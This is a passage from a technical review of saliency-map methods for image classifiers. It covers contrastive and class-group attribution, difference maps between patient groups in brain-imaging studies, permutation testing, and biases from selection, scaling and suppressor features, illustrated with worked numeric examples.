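One backward pass from a class's probability therefore contrasts that class with all the others. A contrastive map is supposed to include the effect of other scores falling, so the usual objection to explaining probabilities, that they can rise for this reason, doesn't apply here. The equivalence is exact for gradients and for Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, but not for integrated gradients, because the probabilities change along the path from the baseline.

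Wang and Wang first tested the maps by nudging the pixels of ImageNet photographs in the direction each map indicated. The weighted map raised the probability and accuracy most, while the ordinary gradient mainly raised the class score. This result is nearly guaranteed by construction, because the weighted map gives the direction in which the probability rises.

A second experiment in *Why Not Other Classes?* is more informative. It used bird photographs in which the second most probable species had a probability above 10%. Each photograph was blurred except for the pixels that counted for that species, or except for those that counted against it. The experiment measured the second species' share of the top two species' combined probability, which was 0.29 before blurring. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiment with their own code in *Reproducibility review of "Why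 Not Other Classes?"*.

| Pixels kept | Ordinary Grad-CAM, original | Ordinary Grad-CAM, repeat | Weighted Grad-CAM, original | Weighted Grad-CAM, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for the second species | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Those against the second species | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

With ordinary Grad-CAM, the share rose whether the researchers kept the evidence for the species or the evidence against it. With weighted Grad-CAM, it rose with the evidence for the species and fell with the evidence against it, as it should.

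Eriksson and colleagues had less success reproducing the heatmaps. Theirs did not look like the originals and had much larger negative areas. They suspect the two teams drew the maps differently, but the original paper doesn't describe how its maps were drawn. They also found an error in one of the original paper's equations, and learned from Wang and Wang that the pixel changes in the first experiment had been three times larger than reported.

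Extending the approach to FullGrad, another saliency method, produced maps with only negative values. These maps looked contrastive only after normalisation. The boundary between evidence for and against a class can therefore depend on how the maps are processed, even when the ranking of the pixels is useful.

### How similar are ordinary maps for two classes?

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured how often this problem occurs beyond the albatross photograph. For each correctly classified image in a sample from ImageNet, they made maps for the two most probable classes and calculated the overlap between the brightest 5% of pixels in each. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%.

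Five common methods related to class activation maps, including Grad-CAM, were tested on four networks and failed in 10 of the 20 combinations. Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet-201, where all five methods passed. But four of the five failed when the maps came from a different layer of DenseNet, so the result depends on the layer as well as the method.

The 50% threshold is lenient, because two random sets of pixels would overlap by only 5%. Passing the test is weak evidence that a map is faithful, since random maps would pass easily. Failing doesn't prove that a map is wrong either, because accurate maps should overlap if the network uses the same pixels for both scores. But maps that overlap heavily do little to explain why the network chose one class over the other.

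Williamson and colleagues propose a contrastive method, also called CASE. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target and averages their gradients. It then removes the part of the target's gradient that lies along that average:

*g*⊥ = *g* − (*g* · *ḡ* / ‖*ḡ*‖²) *ḡ*

where *g* is the target's gradient and *ḡ* is the average gradient of the confused classes. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

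CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks. Covering the brightest 5% of pixels in its maps lowered the network's confidence about as much as doing the same with the other methods' maps. On VGG-19, however, two of the other methods produced larger drops (0.154 and 0.147, compared with 0.132 for CASE).

Removing a shared direction differs from subtracting a map, though, and it can go wrong. In the fruit classifier, with lime as the only confused class, the formula turns the lemon gradient (2, −3, 0.5) into roughly (0.95, 0.15, 1.02). Length now has the largest value, although it doesn't distinguish the two fruits, and greenness has almost disappeared. This happens because the lemon and lime gradients point in nearly opposite directions, and the formula removes opposing components as well as shared ones.

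This matters less if the gradients of confused classes mostly agree, as Williamson and colleagues assume. But training with a softmax can push the scores of two classes in opposite directions, as in the elliptic-curve network. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps for cases where the formula removed nearly the whole gradient, and found none. Their check wouldn't detect the fruit problem, where much of the gradient survives but points to the wrong feature. Subtracting one class's gradient from the other's avoids that problem.

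### Keeping evidence that some classes share

Subtracting one class's score from another's removes the evidence they share, which can hide useful information. A cougar's ear may be good evidence for both "cougar" and "lynx", so it can disappear from the contrast between them even though it helps explain why the network didn't choose "notebook".

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, propose a method that can keep such evidence:

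1. Compute a map for each class in a chosen set.
2. At each pixel, apply a softmax to the classes' attributions, after dividing them by 0.1 to exaggerate the differences. This gives each class a share of the pixel.
3. Multiply each class's attribution by its share, and set the result to zero unless the share is at least slightly above an equal split.

Suppose the ear's attributions are 0.8 for cougar, 0.8 for lynx and 0.1 for notebook. The shares are about 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The cougar and lynx shares are above an equal split of 0.33, so the ear stays in both maps with a value of 0.4. If the set contained only cougar and lynx, their shares would be no higher than an equal split of 0.5, and the ear would disappear from both maps. Shared evidence therefore stays in the maps only if the set includes a class without it. Walter and colleagues suggest, as one option, using the most probable classes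 together with the least probable one.

They tested the method on grids of four ImageNet photographs, measuring how much of each class's positive attribution fell on the right photograph. On ResNet-50, the share rose from 0.72 to 0.91 for Grad-CAM and from 0.42 to 0.58 for integrated gradients. The test suits the method because the chosen set was exactly the four classes in the grid. On a vision transformer, Grad-CAM's share rose only from 0.40 to 0.43.

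In another test, the researchers blurred each image and restored the most important pixels first. The new maps scored about the same as the originals on ResNet-50, and often slightly worse on the transformer. Walter and colleagues argue that this test gives higher scores to maps that cover the whole object. In one of their examples, an existing method produced nearly identical maps for "coffee mug" and "beer glass", while their method highlighted the handle for the mug and the vessel's shape for the glass.

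The 2026 revision of the paper, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, reports improvements for 18 attribution methods on 7 types of network. It identifies using single class scores as a main cause of unspecific maps.

### Questions about classes and groups

Sometimes the alternative is a whole category. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) sort the questions that a saliency map can answer by reference frame and granularity. The reference frame is either pointwise ("Why this?") or contrastive ("Why this and not that?"). The granularity is either a single class, such as "sports car", or a group of classes, such as "car".

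Existing tests mostly cover the pointwise question about a single class, so the researchers added four metrics for other questions. Each metric blacks out the top 10% of a map's pixels, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%, and summarises the effect on the network's probabilities as the area under a curve. The last two columns give the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Question | Metric | Quantity measured | Iterated Integrated Attributions | Integrated gradients |
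|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why sports car and not convertible? | Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) | Sports car's lead after blacking out pixels that favour convertible | 25.07 | 13.48 |
| Why sports car and not other cars? | Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) | Average of sports car's fall and the other cars' mean rise | 5.38 | 2.68 |
| Why car? | Pointwise Group Score (PGS) | Mean fall across all car classes | 46.17 | 27.64 |
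| Why car and not truck? | Contrastive Group Score (CGS) | Average of the cars' mean fall and the trucks' mean rise | 36.4 | 23.5 |

Iterated Integrated Attributions, which integrates gradients over several layers of the network as well as the input, scored highest on all four metrics. Three of the four researchers had helped develop it.

Elisha and colleagues also found higher scores on the two group metrics, PGS and CGS, than on the other two, and concluded that group-level concepts are easier to explain faithfully than distinctions between individual classes. The scores don't support this conclusion, because the metrics have different scales. CCS measures the lead one class still has over another after part of the image is blacked out, while the other metrics measure changes. CCS can also give a high score to an uninformative map. If sports car starts at 80% and convertible at 10%, blacking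 out an irrelevant patch of sky preserves the full 70-point lead.

The published formulas also don't match the reported values. Every group has at least five classes, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. The mean fall across a group therefore can't exceed 20 percentage points, and the same limit applies to CGS. Yet the reported scores are 46 and 36. The researchers may have added up the changes within each group instead of averaging them. If five car classes fall by a total of 80 points, the mean fall is only 16, so summing alone could make group questions look easier.

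Black pixels may add to the gap. Blacking out most of a photograph usually stops a network from recognising any car, so even a poor map can get a high PGS. A high CCS requires the network to keep scoring one kind of car above another. The researchers report similar results with blurring and other ways of hiding pixels, which supports their ranking of the methods but doesn't make the four scales comparable. It would be fairer to score random maps on each metric too, and measure how much each method improves on them.

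All four metrics rank the five methods tested on ResNet-50 in the same order. This could mean that the best method is best for every question, or that all four metrics mostly measure how well a method finds the object.

Elisha and colleagues adapt existing methods to contrast a class with a group by subtracting the sum of the group's scores from the class's score. This creates a further problem if the scores are taken before the softmax, as in their Grad-CAM example. Adding 1 to every score then changes the result, even though the probabilities stay the same. If the group is nine other cars, the class's score rises by 1 and the group's total by 9, so the difference falls by 8. Subtracting the group's mean score avoids this.

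### Averaging contrastive maps over a class

To find out what generally separates lemons from limes according to a network, we can compute the contrastive map for each lemon and average the results:

*Cᵢ* = (1/*n*) × Σ ∂(*S*ᴬ(*x*) − *S*ᴮ(*x*))/∂*xᵢ*

where the sum runs over the *n* lemons, A is lemon and B is lime. This equals the average lemon map minus the average lime map, provided that both averages use the same lemons. Subtracting a lime map averaged over limes is a different calculation, because the inputs change as well as the score.

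The alternative class should usually be the same for every input in the average. If we contrast each lemon with its own second most probable class, some maps will explain "lemon, not lime" and others "lemon, not orange". Greenness might count against lemon in the first case and for it in the second, so it would cancel in the average. Grouping the lemons by their second most probable class and averaging each group separately prevents this.

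If we compute weighted contrast from the probability, we need to divide each map by *Pₜ*(1 − *Pₜ*) before averaging so that uncertain images don't dominate the result. It is also best to keep negative values until the average is complete, because removing them earlier would discard the kind of evidence lost in the two-cell example from every map.

Averaging pixel by pixel still requires aligned images. For ordinary photographs, we can instead add up the contrastive attributions inside a named segment, such as a mug's handle. We then average these totals over the class, counting images without the segment as zero. With a complete method, the result is how many points the handle adds, on average, to the lead of "coffee mug" over "beer glass", compared with the baseline.

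## Subtracting the combined maps of two groups

Instead of contrasting two scores on the same lemons, researchers more often average the lemon map over lemons and the lime map over limes, then subtract. The result is a difference map. For gradient saliency and two groups A and B, it is

*D* = Eᴬ[∇*S*ᴬ] − Eᴮ[∇*S*ᴮ]

where ∇*S*ᴬ is the gradient of A's class score and Eᴬ is the average over the inputs in group A.

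### A change of score and a change of inputs

To separate the effect of changing the score from the effect of changing the inputs, we can add and subtract Eᴬ[∇*S*ᴮ], the gradient of B's score averaged over group A:

*D* = Eᴬ[∇(*S*ᴬ − *S*ᴮ)] + (Eᴬ[∇*S*ᴮ] − Eᴮ[∇*S*ᴮ])

The term before the plus sign is the average contrastive map for group A. In the bracket after it, the score stays the same while the inputs switch from one group to the other. The bracket is zero in a linear model, so the difference map and the contrastive map for the original fruit classifier are both (3, −6, 0).

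In a nonlinear model, the bracket can be nonzero for features that play no part in the decision. Suppose length raises both fruit scores by 0.5 per unit up to a length of 4 and has no effect beyond that. All limes are shorter than 4, but only 30% of lemons are. The average slope for length is then 0.15 in the lemon map and 0.5 in the lime map, so length gets −0.35 in the difference map. But length always adds the same amount to both scores, so it never helps the model tell a lemon from a lime.

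The split also depends on which group we use for the contrast. Suppose the cap applies only to the lemon score, as in the earlier example. The average slopes for length are:

| | Lemon score | Lime score |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged over lemons | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Averaged over limes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The difference map subtracts the bottom right cell from the top left one, which again gives −0.35. All of this difference comes from the change of score if we contrast the scores on lemons, and from the change of inputs if we contrast them on limes, where the scores have equal slopes. Both accounts are correct, because length affects the two scores differently only for long fruit. Publishing all four averages avoids having to choose between them and takes one extra backward pass per input.

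### One score for both groups

Many medical networks have a single output, such as a predicted age. The maps for both groups are then computed for the same score, so the contrast term is zero and the difference map comes entirely from the difference between the groups' inputs. What this map shows depends on the attribution method.

Take a linear score with weights (2, −1, 0) and two groups with different average features:

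| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of group A | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Mean of group B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference in the data | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Difference in gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in gradient × input | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient difference is zero because the model responds to both groups in the same way. The gradient × input difference attributes the whole 4-point gap between group A's average score of 5 and group B's average score of 1 to feature 1. Feature 3 differs most in the data but doesn't affect the score, so a difference map doesn't reliably show how the groups differ. Feature 2 does affect the score, but it is blank on the map because its average is the same in both groups, so a blank area may still affect the score.

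Integrated gradients with a shared baseline works the same way in nonlinear models. The difference map adds up to the difference in average score, but only if both groups' maps explain the same score. If each map explains its own class, two classes with opposite gradients can have the same gradient × input map, which makes the difference zero even when the features separate the groups well.

### Lewy bodies and brain age

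Ahmadi, Armstrong and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based MRI analysis reveals Lewy body co-pathology accelerates brain aging*, trained a single-score network of this kind to estimate age from brain scans of people without cognitive impairment, then applied it to 803 people with impairment. Spinal fluid tests showed which had signs of Alzheimer's disease and which had Lewy bodies, clumps of misfolded protein that often accompany Alzheimer's. On average, the network overestimated age by 6.6 years in people with both and by 4.3 years in people with Alzheimer's alone.

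The researchers averaged the gradient maps within each group and subtracted the averages. When they subtracted the average for Alzheimer's alone from the average for both conditions, the resulting map was brightest near the basal forebrain, parts of the medial temporal lobe and a few other regions. They concluded that these regions contributed more to the network's predictions when both conditions were present.

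That conclusion needs care because, as in the linear example, a linear brain-age model would produce a blank gradient difference however large the age gap was. The map shows where the network's sensitivity differs between the groups, not what made one group look older. Integrated gradients, with the average unimpaired scan as the baseline, would measure that more directly. The researchers got similar maps with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of each scan, but SmoothGrad also measures sensitivity, so it has the same limitation.

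Ahmadi and colleagues used the maps only to suggest hypotheses, and tested for tissue loss by measuring brain volumes. The medial temporal lobe shrank by 0.12 cm³ more per year in people with both conditions than in those with Alzheimer's alone, and the other main regions they chose also shrank faster. But they had chosen the regions partly from earlier research, and dementia shrinks much of the brain. Measuring regions the map did not highlight would show whether it had highlighted the right ones.

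### Two models, or one group and everything else

We can also compare two models on one group. The inputs are identical, so any difference comes from the models. Hinns and Martens did this with their biased and less biased action classifiers. But retraining alone can change a map, so a difference between two kinds of model is informative only if it is larger than the difference between two training runs of the same kind.

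In *Disease detection and classification in temporal lobe epilepsy*, Kaestner, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of diagnosing epilepsy from brain scans. The step-wise approach used one network to separate patients from healthy people and another to separate left-sided from right-sided epilepsy. The simultaneous approach used a single network to sort scans into all three groups. They then correlated the average saliency of each brain region between the two approaches. The correlation was much lower for left versus right than for detecting epilepsy. Accuracy also differed more there, with the step-wise approach 12.7% better on left versus right and 2.8% better on detecting epilepsy. Correlation ignores the overall scale of each map, which is useful when two networks produce maps on different scales, but it doesn't show which regions differ.

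It is also possible to compare a group with the whole dataset, as mathematicians did to find which edges of a graph mattered to a network. The dataset average includes the group itself, which weakens the contrast. If the group makes up a share *p* of the data, then

Eᴬ − Eᵃˡˡ = (1 − *p*)(Eᴬ − Eʳᵉˢᵗ)

where each E is an average map of the same score. For a group that makes up 80% of the data, the difference is only a fifth as large as it would be against everyone else. And if the dataset contains only two groups, their maps are mirror images by construction, apart from scale.

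### Expert and novice labels

In *Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies*, Wong, Tang and colleagues (2022) compared two models on the same images to study the effect of expertise. Five neuropathology experts and two undergraduates each labelled 20,099 images of amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in Alzheimer's disease. The researchers trained one model on an undergraduate's labels and the other on a consensus that counted a type of deposit as present if at least two experts had marked it.

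They made a guided Grad-CAM map (a finer-grained variant of Grad-CAM) from each network for every test image. They then turned each map into on and off pixels at a series of brightness thresholds and subtracted the novice map from the consensus map. Subtracting within each image removes the variation between images, which remains when comparing two different groups.

Most pixels matched, and those that differed were usually on in the novice map and off in the consensus map. Most of the pixels that were on in the consensus map were also on in the novice map. The researchers concluded that the network trained by experts had learned to focus on more specific features.

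A difference in brightness alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose the novice map is (200, 120, 60) and the consensus map is half as bright, (100, 60, 30). At a threshold of 100, the first two pixels are on in the novice map, but only the first is on in the consensus map. The two maps rank the pixels identically, so neither is more focused. Comparing the brightest 5% of pixels in each map would remove this effect.

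The consensus labels differ from the novices' labels both because they come from experts and because they combine several people's opinions. Wong and colleagues noticed that the consensus maps also seemed more specific than those from networks trained on a single expert, so part of the effect may come from combining opinions. Comparing single experts with single novices would separate this from the effect of expertise, but the study had only two novices, and the researchers call for further studies.

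### Testing a difference map

Two groups' average maps will never be identical, so we need to know which differences are larger than chance would produce. Brain researchers already had a procedure for comparing scans, and they now apply it to saliency maps:

1. **Registration.** Software fits each scan to a standard brain and applies the same transformation to its saliency map, so that each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) represents roughly the same place in everyone.
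2. **Smoothing.** Each voxel becomes a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which reduces noise and makes small errors in registration matter less.
3. **A linear model at each voxel.** The model predicts a person's saliency from their group and, if needed, other variables such as age.
4. **Permutation.** The researchers shuffle the group labels thousands of times and recalculate the difference each time. The P-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.
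5. **Correction for many locations.** With 100,000 voxels, about 5,000 would pass a 5% test by chance.

The linear model for person *j* at voxel *v* is

*Aⱼ*(*v*) = β₀(*v*) + β₁(*v*) × *groupⱼ* + β₂(*v*) × *ageⱼ* + error

where *group* is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Without the age term, β₁ is simply the difference map. With it, β₁ is the difference we would expect between people of the same age.

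A permutation test needs enough people. There are only 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, so the smallest possible one-sided P-value is 1/70, or 1.4%. That would not remain significant after any correction for thousands of voxels.

A common correction records the largest difference anywhere in the map for each shuffle. A difference between the real groups is significant only if it exceeds this maximum in at least 95% of shuffles. Many studies first apply threshold-free cluster enhancement, which raises a voxel's value if its neighbours are also high. This makes broad, weak differences easier to detect, but a voxel's significance then depends partly on its neighbours.

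Like a standard error, a P-value from these tests applies only to the network that produced the maps.

### Parkinson's disease and its relatives

In *Automatic identification of Parkinsonism using clinical multi-contrast brain MRI*, Suo, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this procedure on a network that separates Parkinson's disease from Parkinson-plus syndromes, a group of disorders with similar symptoms. The network classified 81% of the 338 people in the test set correctly. They made occlusion maps, which show how the network's output changes when part of the scan is covered.

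In the average maps, the most important areas were the sensorimotor cortex and structures near the midline, including the cerebellum, brain stem and basal ganglia. The difference map was significant at the 5% level after cluster enhancement. Areas toward the back of the brain mattered more for Parkinson's disease, while the brain stem, basal ganglia and ventricles mattered more for the other disorders.

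Each group's maps show what supported its own diagnosis, so the maps being subtracted differ in both the score they explain and the inputs they come from. Subtracting them can therefore hide the best evidence. If a shrunken midbrain supports Parkinson-plus as strongly as a normal one supports Parkinson's disease, covering the midbrain weakens the correct diagnosis by the same amount in both groups, and the difference is zero. The cerebellum might be an example, since Suo and colleagues list it among the areas that contributed to the classification but not among those that differed between the groups.

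### Keeping only the correct cases

The maps came only from people the network had classified correctly, 160 of 173 with Parkinson's disease and 114 of 165 with Parkinson-plus. Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026) also used only correct classifications in *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, reasoning that a map of a wrong prediction may highlight regions that don't support a correct one.

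But this selection can create a difference where there was none. Suppose a network assigns people to group A if they have a bright spot and to group B if they don't. Half of the people in each group have the spot, which is unrelated to either disease, so the network is right half of the time. Across everyone, the spot contributes equally in both groups, and the difference map is blank. Among the correct cases, everyone in group A has the spot and nobody in group B does. The difference map now shows the spot with a tiny P-value, even though the network does no better than chance.

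Shuffling the labels of the selected people doesn't help, because the selection has already tied the maps to the labels. A fairer test would shuffle the diagnoses of everyone in the test set and, after each shuffle, keep only the people whose shuffled diagnosis matches the network's prediction. This would show how large a difference the selection alone produces.

The parkinsonism network's accuracy was well above chance, so selection is unlikely to explain its whole difference map. But selection removed 31% of the Parkinson-plus group and only 8% of the other group, leaving the Parkinson-plus patients with the most recognisable scans. One of the disorders in that group, progressive supranuclear palsy, visibly shrinks the midbrain, so the midline result may mostly describe patients with that disorder. The study had too few patients to analyse each disorder separately.

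Keeping the misclassified people allows another comparison. If Parkinson-plus patients whom the network mistook for Parkinson's patients have the same maps as real Parkinson's patients, the maps follow the network's prediction and add little information about the disease.

### Choosing the networks and the scans

Selection can also happen earlier, in the choice of network. Jelitzki and colleagues trained seven kinds of network to separate 101 people with schizophrenia from 91 healthy people. All seven had similar accuracy, but some relied mainly on areas outside the brain. The researchers kept two networks for the group comparison, and one criterion was that the centre of the saliency should differ clearly between patients and controls.

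Both networks then showed a significant difference between patients and controls. The P-values are too low, because the researchers had picked these networks partly for such a difference, using maps from the same scans. The most significant 1% of voxels in one network's cluster didn't overlap with those in the other's, but the full clusters shared an area, mainly in the right frontal lobe.

Training scans cause a related problem, because a network can memorise them. Jiménez-Farfán, Constantine-Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies in neuropsychiatric subtypes*, studied 364 people with Parkinson's disease: 49 with apathy, 64 with impulse control disorders, 23 with both and 228 with neither. They made saliency maps for all 364, including people whose scans they had used for training. The maps for each of the three groups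 with symptoms differed significantly from those for the group with neither, in prefrontal, temporal and cerebellar areas, but did not differ significantly from one another.

How the researchers balanced the training data might explain this pattern. They kept only 20% of the training samples from the largest group (people without symptoms), 75% of those from the impulse control group and all of those from the other two. The network therefore had less chance to memorise scans from the largest group, and the difference map may partly separate familiar scans from unfamiliar ones. Accuracy was 100% for the three groups with symptoms and 83% for the largest group, which fits this explanation. Repeating the comparison using only maps of held-out scans would settle the question.

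The researchers next compared the two groups' brain texture in the areas the maps had highlighted and found eight differences. They acknowledge that this is partly circular, because the maps came from the same patients.

### Scale

Scaling each map separately distorts difference maps in the same way as contrastive maps. Suppose the average maps of groups A and B are (6, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 2):

| Scaling | A minus B |
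|---|---|
| None | 4, 0, 0 |
| Both maps divided by 6 | 0.67, 0, 0 |
| Each map divided by its own maximum | 0, −0.67, −0.67 |
| Each map divided by its own sum | 0.27, −0.13, −0.13 |

Only the first feature differs between the groups. Dividing each map by its maximum hides that difference and creates false differences in two other features. Dividing each map by its sum keeps the real difference but makes the features that are equal in both groups appear to favour group B.

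The safest choice for two groups under one network is therefore to leave the maps unscaled or divide both by the same number. If one group's map is brighter everywhere, that is a real difference in how strongly the network responds. To check whether the pattern also differs, we can scale each map separately and publish both results. Comparisons between networks may need separate scaling, as in the ink study, but then only the patterns are comparable.

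In the schizophrenia study, Jelitzki and colleagues left the maps unscaled, so their test could detect a difference in overall strength. In the Parkinson's study, Jiménez-Farfán and colleagues first scaled every person's map to a common range, so their test mostly compared patterns.

### Unequal groups

Subtracting two averages doesn't require groups of equal size, but the smaller group determines most of the noise. If individual maps have a standard deviation of σ at some voxel, the standard error of the difference is

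σ × √(1/*n*ᴬ + 1/*n*ᴮ)

In the Lewy body study, 46 people had Lewy bodies without Alzheimer's disease and 396 had Alzheimer's without Lewy bodies. The standard error for comparing them is 0.16σ. Two groups of 221, with the same total, would give 0.10σ.

Taking absolute values after averaging also adds a bias. If a voxel's saliency is pure noise with standard deviation σ, the absolute value of its average is about 0.12σ for 46 people and 0.04σ for 396. The smaller group's map then looks brighter everywhere, and subtracting the larger group's map doesn't remove the excess. Using random subsets of 46 people from the larger group would make the comparison fairer.

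Small groups are also more vulnerable to outliers. *Explainable 3D CNNs link regional and network level disruption in early Parkinson's* (2025) averages saliency within each area of a brain atlas, which requires far fewer comparisons than testing every voxel. Patients had the highest values in the left frontal lobe, while the healthy group's saliency was more even between the two sides of the brain. But in areas with high averages, a few people tended to have much higher saliency than the rest. Comparing medians as well as means would show whether a difference between the groups depends on those people.

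### Matching the groups

Even a precise difference between groups may have nothing to do with the condition that defines them. Suppose a network uses the size of the brain's ventricles, which grow with age, and their contribution to the score rises by 0.1 points a year. If the patients are ten years older than the controls on average, the ventricles' average contribution will differ between the groups by 1 point even if the disease doesn't affect them.

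Differences like this are common. In the epilepsy study, the patients were about four years older than the healthy group, and the researchers didn't adjust for age. In the Lewy body study, 52% of people with both conditions had dementia, compared with 41% of those with Alzheimer's alone. The researchers adjusted the age gaps and brain volumes for cognitive status, but they subtracted the maps without this adjustment. Some of the difference between the maps may therefore reflect more advanced illness rather than Lewy bodies.

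Researchers can choose groups with similar ages, or add age to the linear model at each voxel. Jiménez-Farfán and colleagues added sex and head size to their model in this way. Adjusting for age with the model relies on the groups overlapping in age and on saliency changing with age roughly as modeled. Adjusting for a consequence of the disease, such as memory loss, can remove part of the effect under study.

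Adjusting the maps doesn't change the network. If the patients in the training data were older, the network may have learned to use age as a shortcut. A difference map adjusted for age would then hide the shortcut while the network still used it. The unadjusted map is better for auditing the network, and the adjusted one is better for studying the disease.

### Comparing features instead of maps

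Subtracting maps requires aligned images. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, avoid this by comparing one image with a reference group inside the network. They average each channel of the last convolutional layer over the image, which gives a list of numbers *z* that doesn't depend on where things are. They then weight the channels by

*w* = *V*⁻¹(*z* − μ)

where μ is the average list for the reference group and *V* measures how the group's lists vary around it. The saliency map is the sum of the image's channels, each multiplied by its weight.

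Dividing by the variation gives more weight to channels in which the image is unusual for the group. Suppose an image differs from the average by 2 in one channel and 1 in another, the channels vary independently, and their entries in *V* are 4 and 0.5. The weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/0.5 = 2, so the channel with the smaller difference gets the larger weight.

The reference group determines what the map shows. If the reference is all other classes, the map shows what is distinctive about the image, and if it is one other class, the map shows why the image doesn't belong to that class. The reference can also be the image's own class. For example, a comparison of handwritten zeros that a network had misread, mostly as sixes, with ordinary zeros highlighted broken loops and stray marks.

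The formula doesn't use the classifier's weights. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the method also works for networks without classes. But the map can therefore highlight a difference that doesn't affect the decision. If the three features in the earlier example, with weights (2, −1, 0), are channels that vary equally and independently, then an image with group A's average values, compared with group B, gets channel weights proportional to (2, 0, 5). The third channel dominates the map even though its weight in the classifier is 0.

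On chest X-rays, DiffCAM matched the areas that doctors had marked as possible pneumonia slightly better than Grad-CAM did (0.492 compared with 0.467, on a scale where 1 is perfect). This is evidence that DiffCAM finds abnormal tissue, but a map can do that without showing what the classifier used. DiffCAM performed about as well as existing methods in a test on ImageNet photographs, which measured how far the network's confidence fell when the most important pixels were replaced.

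## What a combined map can get wrong, and how to test it

A standard error or a permutation test shows how much a combined map would change with a different sample of inputs. Neither can detect a mistake that the attribution method makes on every input, because every sample contains the same mistake.

### Noise averages out, but bias does not

Suppose a pixel doesn't affect the score, so its correct attribution is 0, but each map gives it 0.3 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If we average *n* independent maps, the mean squared error is

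bias² + variance/*n* = 0.3² + 1/*n*

| Maps averaged | Mean squared error | Bias, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.0901 | 30 |

If the maps are biased, combining 10,000 of them instead of 100 barely reduces the error but makes the wrong value look far more certain. Subtracting one group's map from the other's removes the bias only if it is the same in both groups. If the bias is 0.3 in one group and 0.1 in the other, the difference map will still be off by 0.2.

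*Fact or Artifact?* (Landt-Hayen, Claus and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of error in averaged relevance maps. The team trained networks to tell El Niño from La Niña, the warm and cold states of the tropical Pacific, using maps of sea surface temperature. One was an echo state network, which processes each map one column at a time and keeps its random input weights fixed. Its average relevance map had horizontal stripes and was brightest over the sea between South Africa and Antarctica.

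The stripes came from the random input weights, which differ from row to row but are the same for every input. The passage looked bright because the method gives each column a share of the relevance, and where land takes up most of a column, a few ocean cells split the whole share. In tests on artificial images, both artefacts disappeared when the researchers shuffled the valid cells and fed them to the network in equal-sized pieces.

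The stripes may still describe that network accurately, since it weights some rows more than others, but a climate scientist would be wrong to interpret them as a weather pattern.

### Features that only cancel noise

A map can also accurately show which features the network uses but mislead readers about the class. The standard example is a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the class but helps the model remove noise from another feature. Haufe and colleagues drew brain researchers' attention to the problem in 2014.

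Suppose a scan has two features:

- *x*₁ = *s* + *d*
- *x*₂ = *d*

Here *s* is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, and *d* is scanner noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The best model subtracts *x*₂ from *x*₁, which leaves *s* and classifies everyone correctly. Its gradient is (1, −1) for every scan, so the class average is also (1, −1), and *x*₂ gets as much weight as *x*₁. Yet *x*₂ has the same distribution in patients and healthy people. If *x*₂ were a brain region, a doctor who took its bright spot on the map for diseased tissue would be wrong.

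The gradient map is still faithful, because the model needs *x*₂. With *x*₂ set to zero, the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 69%.

Other ways of combining the maps treat the suppressor differently. The signed average of gradient × input over the patients is (1, 0), because the noise averages to zero. The average of the absolute values is about (1.8, 1.6), so the suppressor again gets a large value. For linear models, Haufe and colleagues recommended multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. The product measures how each feature varies with the score. With equal numbers of patients and healthy people, it is (1, 0).

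### Benchmarks with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct map for most networks, so *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) uses a task designed to determine it. Each image contains circular and square frames, and a network has to decide which shape covers more pixels. Compared with a blank image, every pixel of a circle should count for "circles" and every pixel of a square against it. The researchers trained the network on 450,000 images so that it would learn this rule almost exactly. It classified over 99% of test images correctly.

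They then correlated each method's maps with the correct ones:

| Method | Correlation in the worked examples |
|---|---|
| LRP with a mixture of rules | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input, Deep SHAP | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | About 0.4 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Averaging would help with some of these errors, since the gradient-based methods were inaccurate mostly because of noise. The noise was much worse in a deeper network that counted atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) in climate simulations.

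Deep Taylor decomposition yields only positive scores, so even the frames that counted against the answer got positive values. Averaging can't fix this error. PatternAttribution, which is designed to separate the signal in each input from distracting information, also had trouble with signs. An average of such maps would show where the frames tend to be, but not which ones support the class.

In a second test, Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same. Because the pixels inside the frames were now zero, gradient × input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and most versions of LRP gave them no attribution. Converting temperatures from kelvins to degrees Celsius could have a similar effect on a climate map, and averaging over more days would not remove it.

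Knowing the rule used to label the images doesn't guarantee that we know which features the network uses, though. Landt-Hayen and colleagues made artificial images with two squares, where only the left square differed between classes. A simple network classified every image correctly, but the left square received only 48% of the relevance that fell on the squares. After they retrained the network with a penalty on large weights, the left square received all of that relevance. The attribution method was the same both times, so the first network had probably learned a more roundabout solution.

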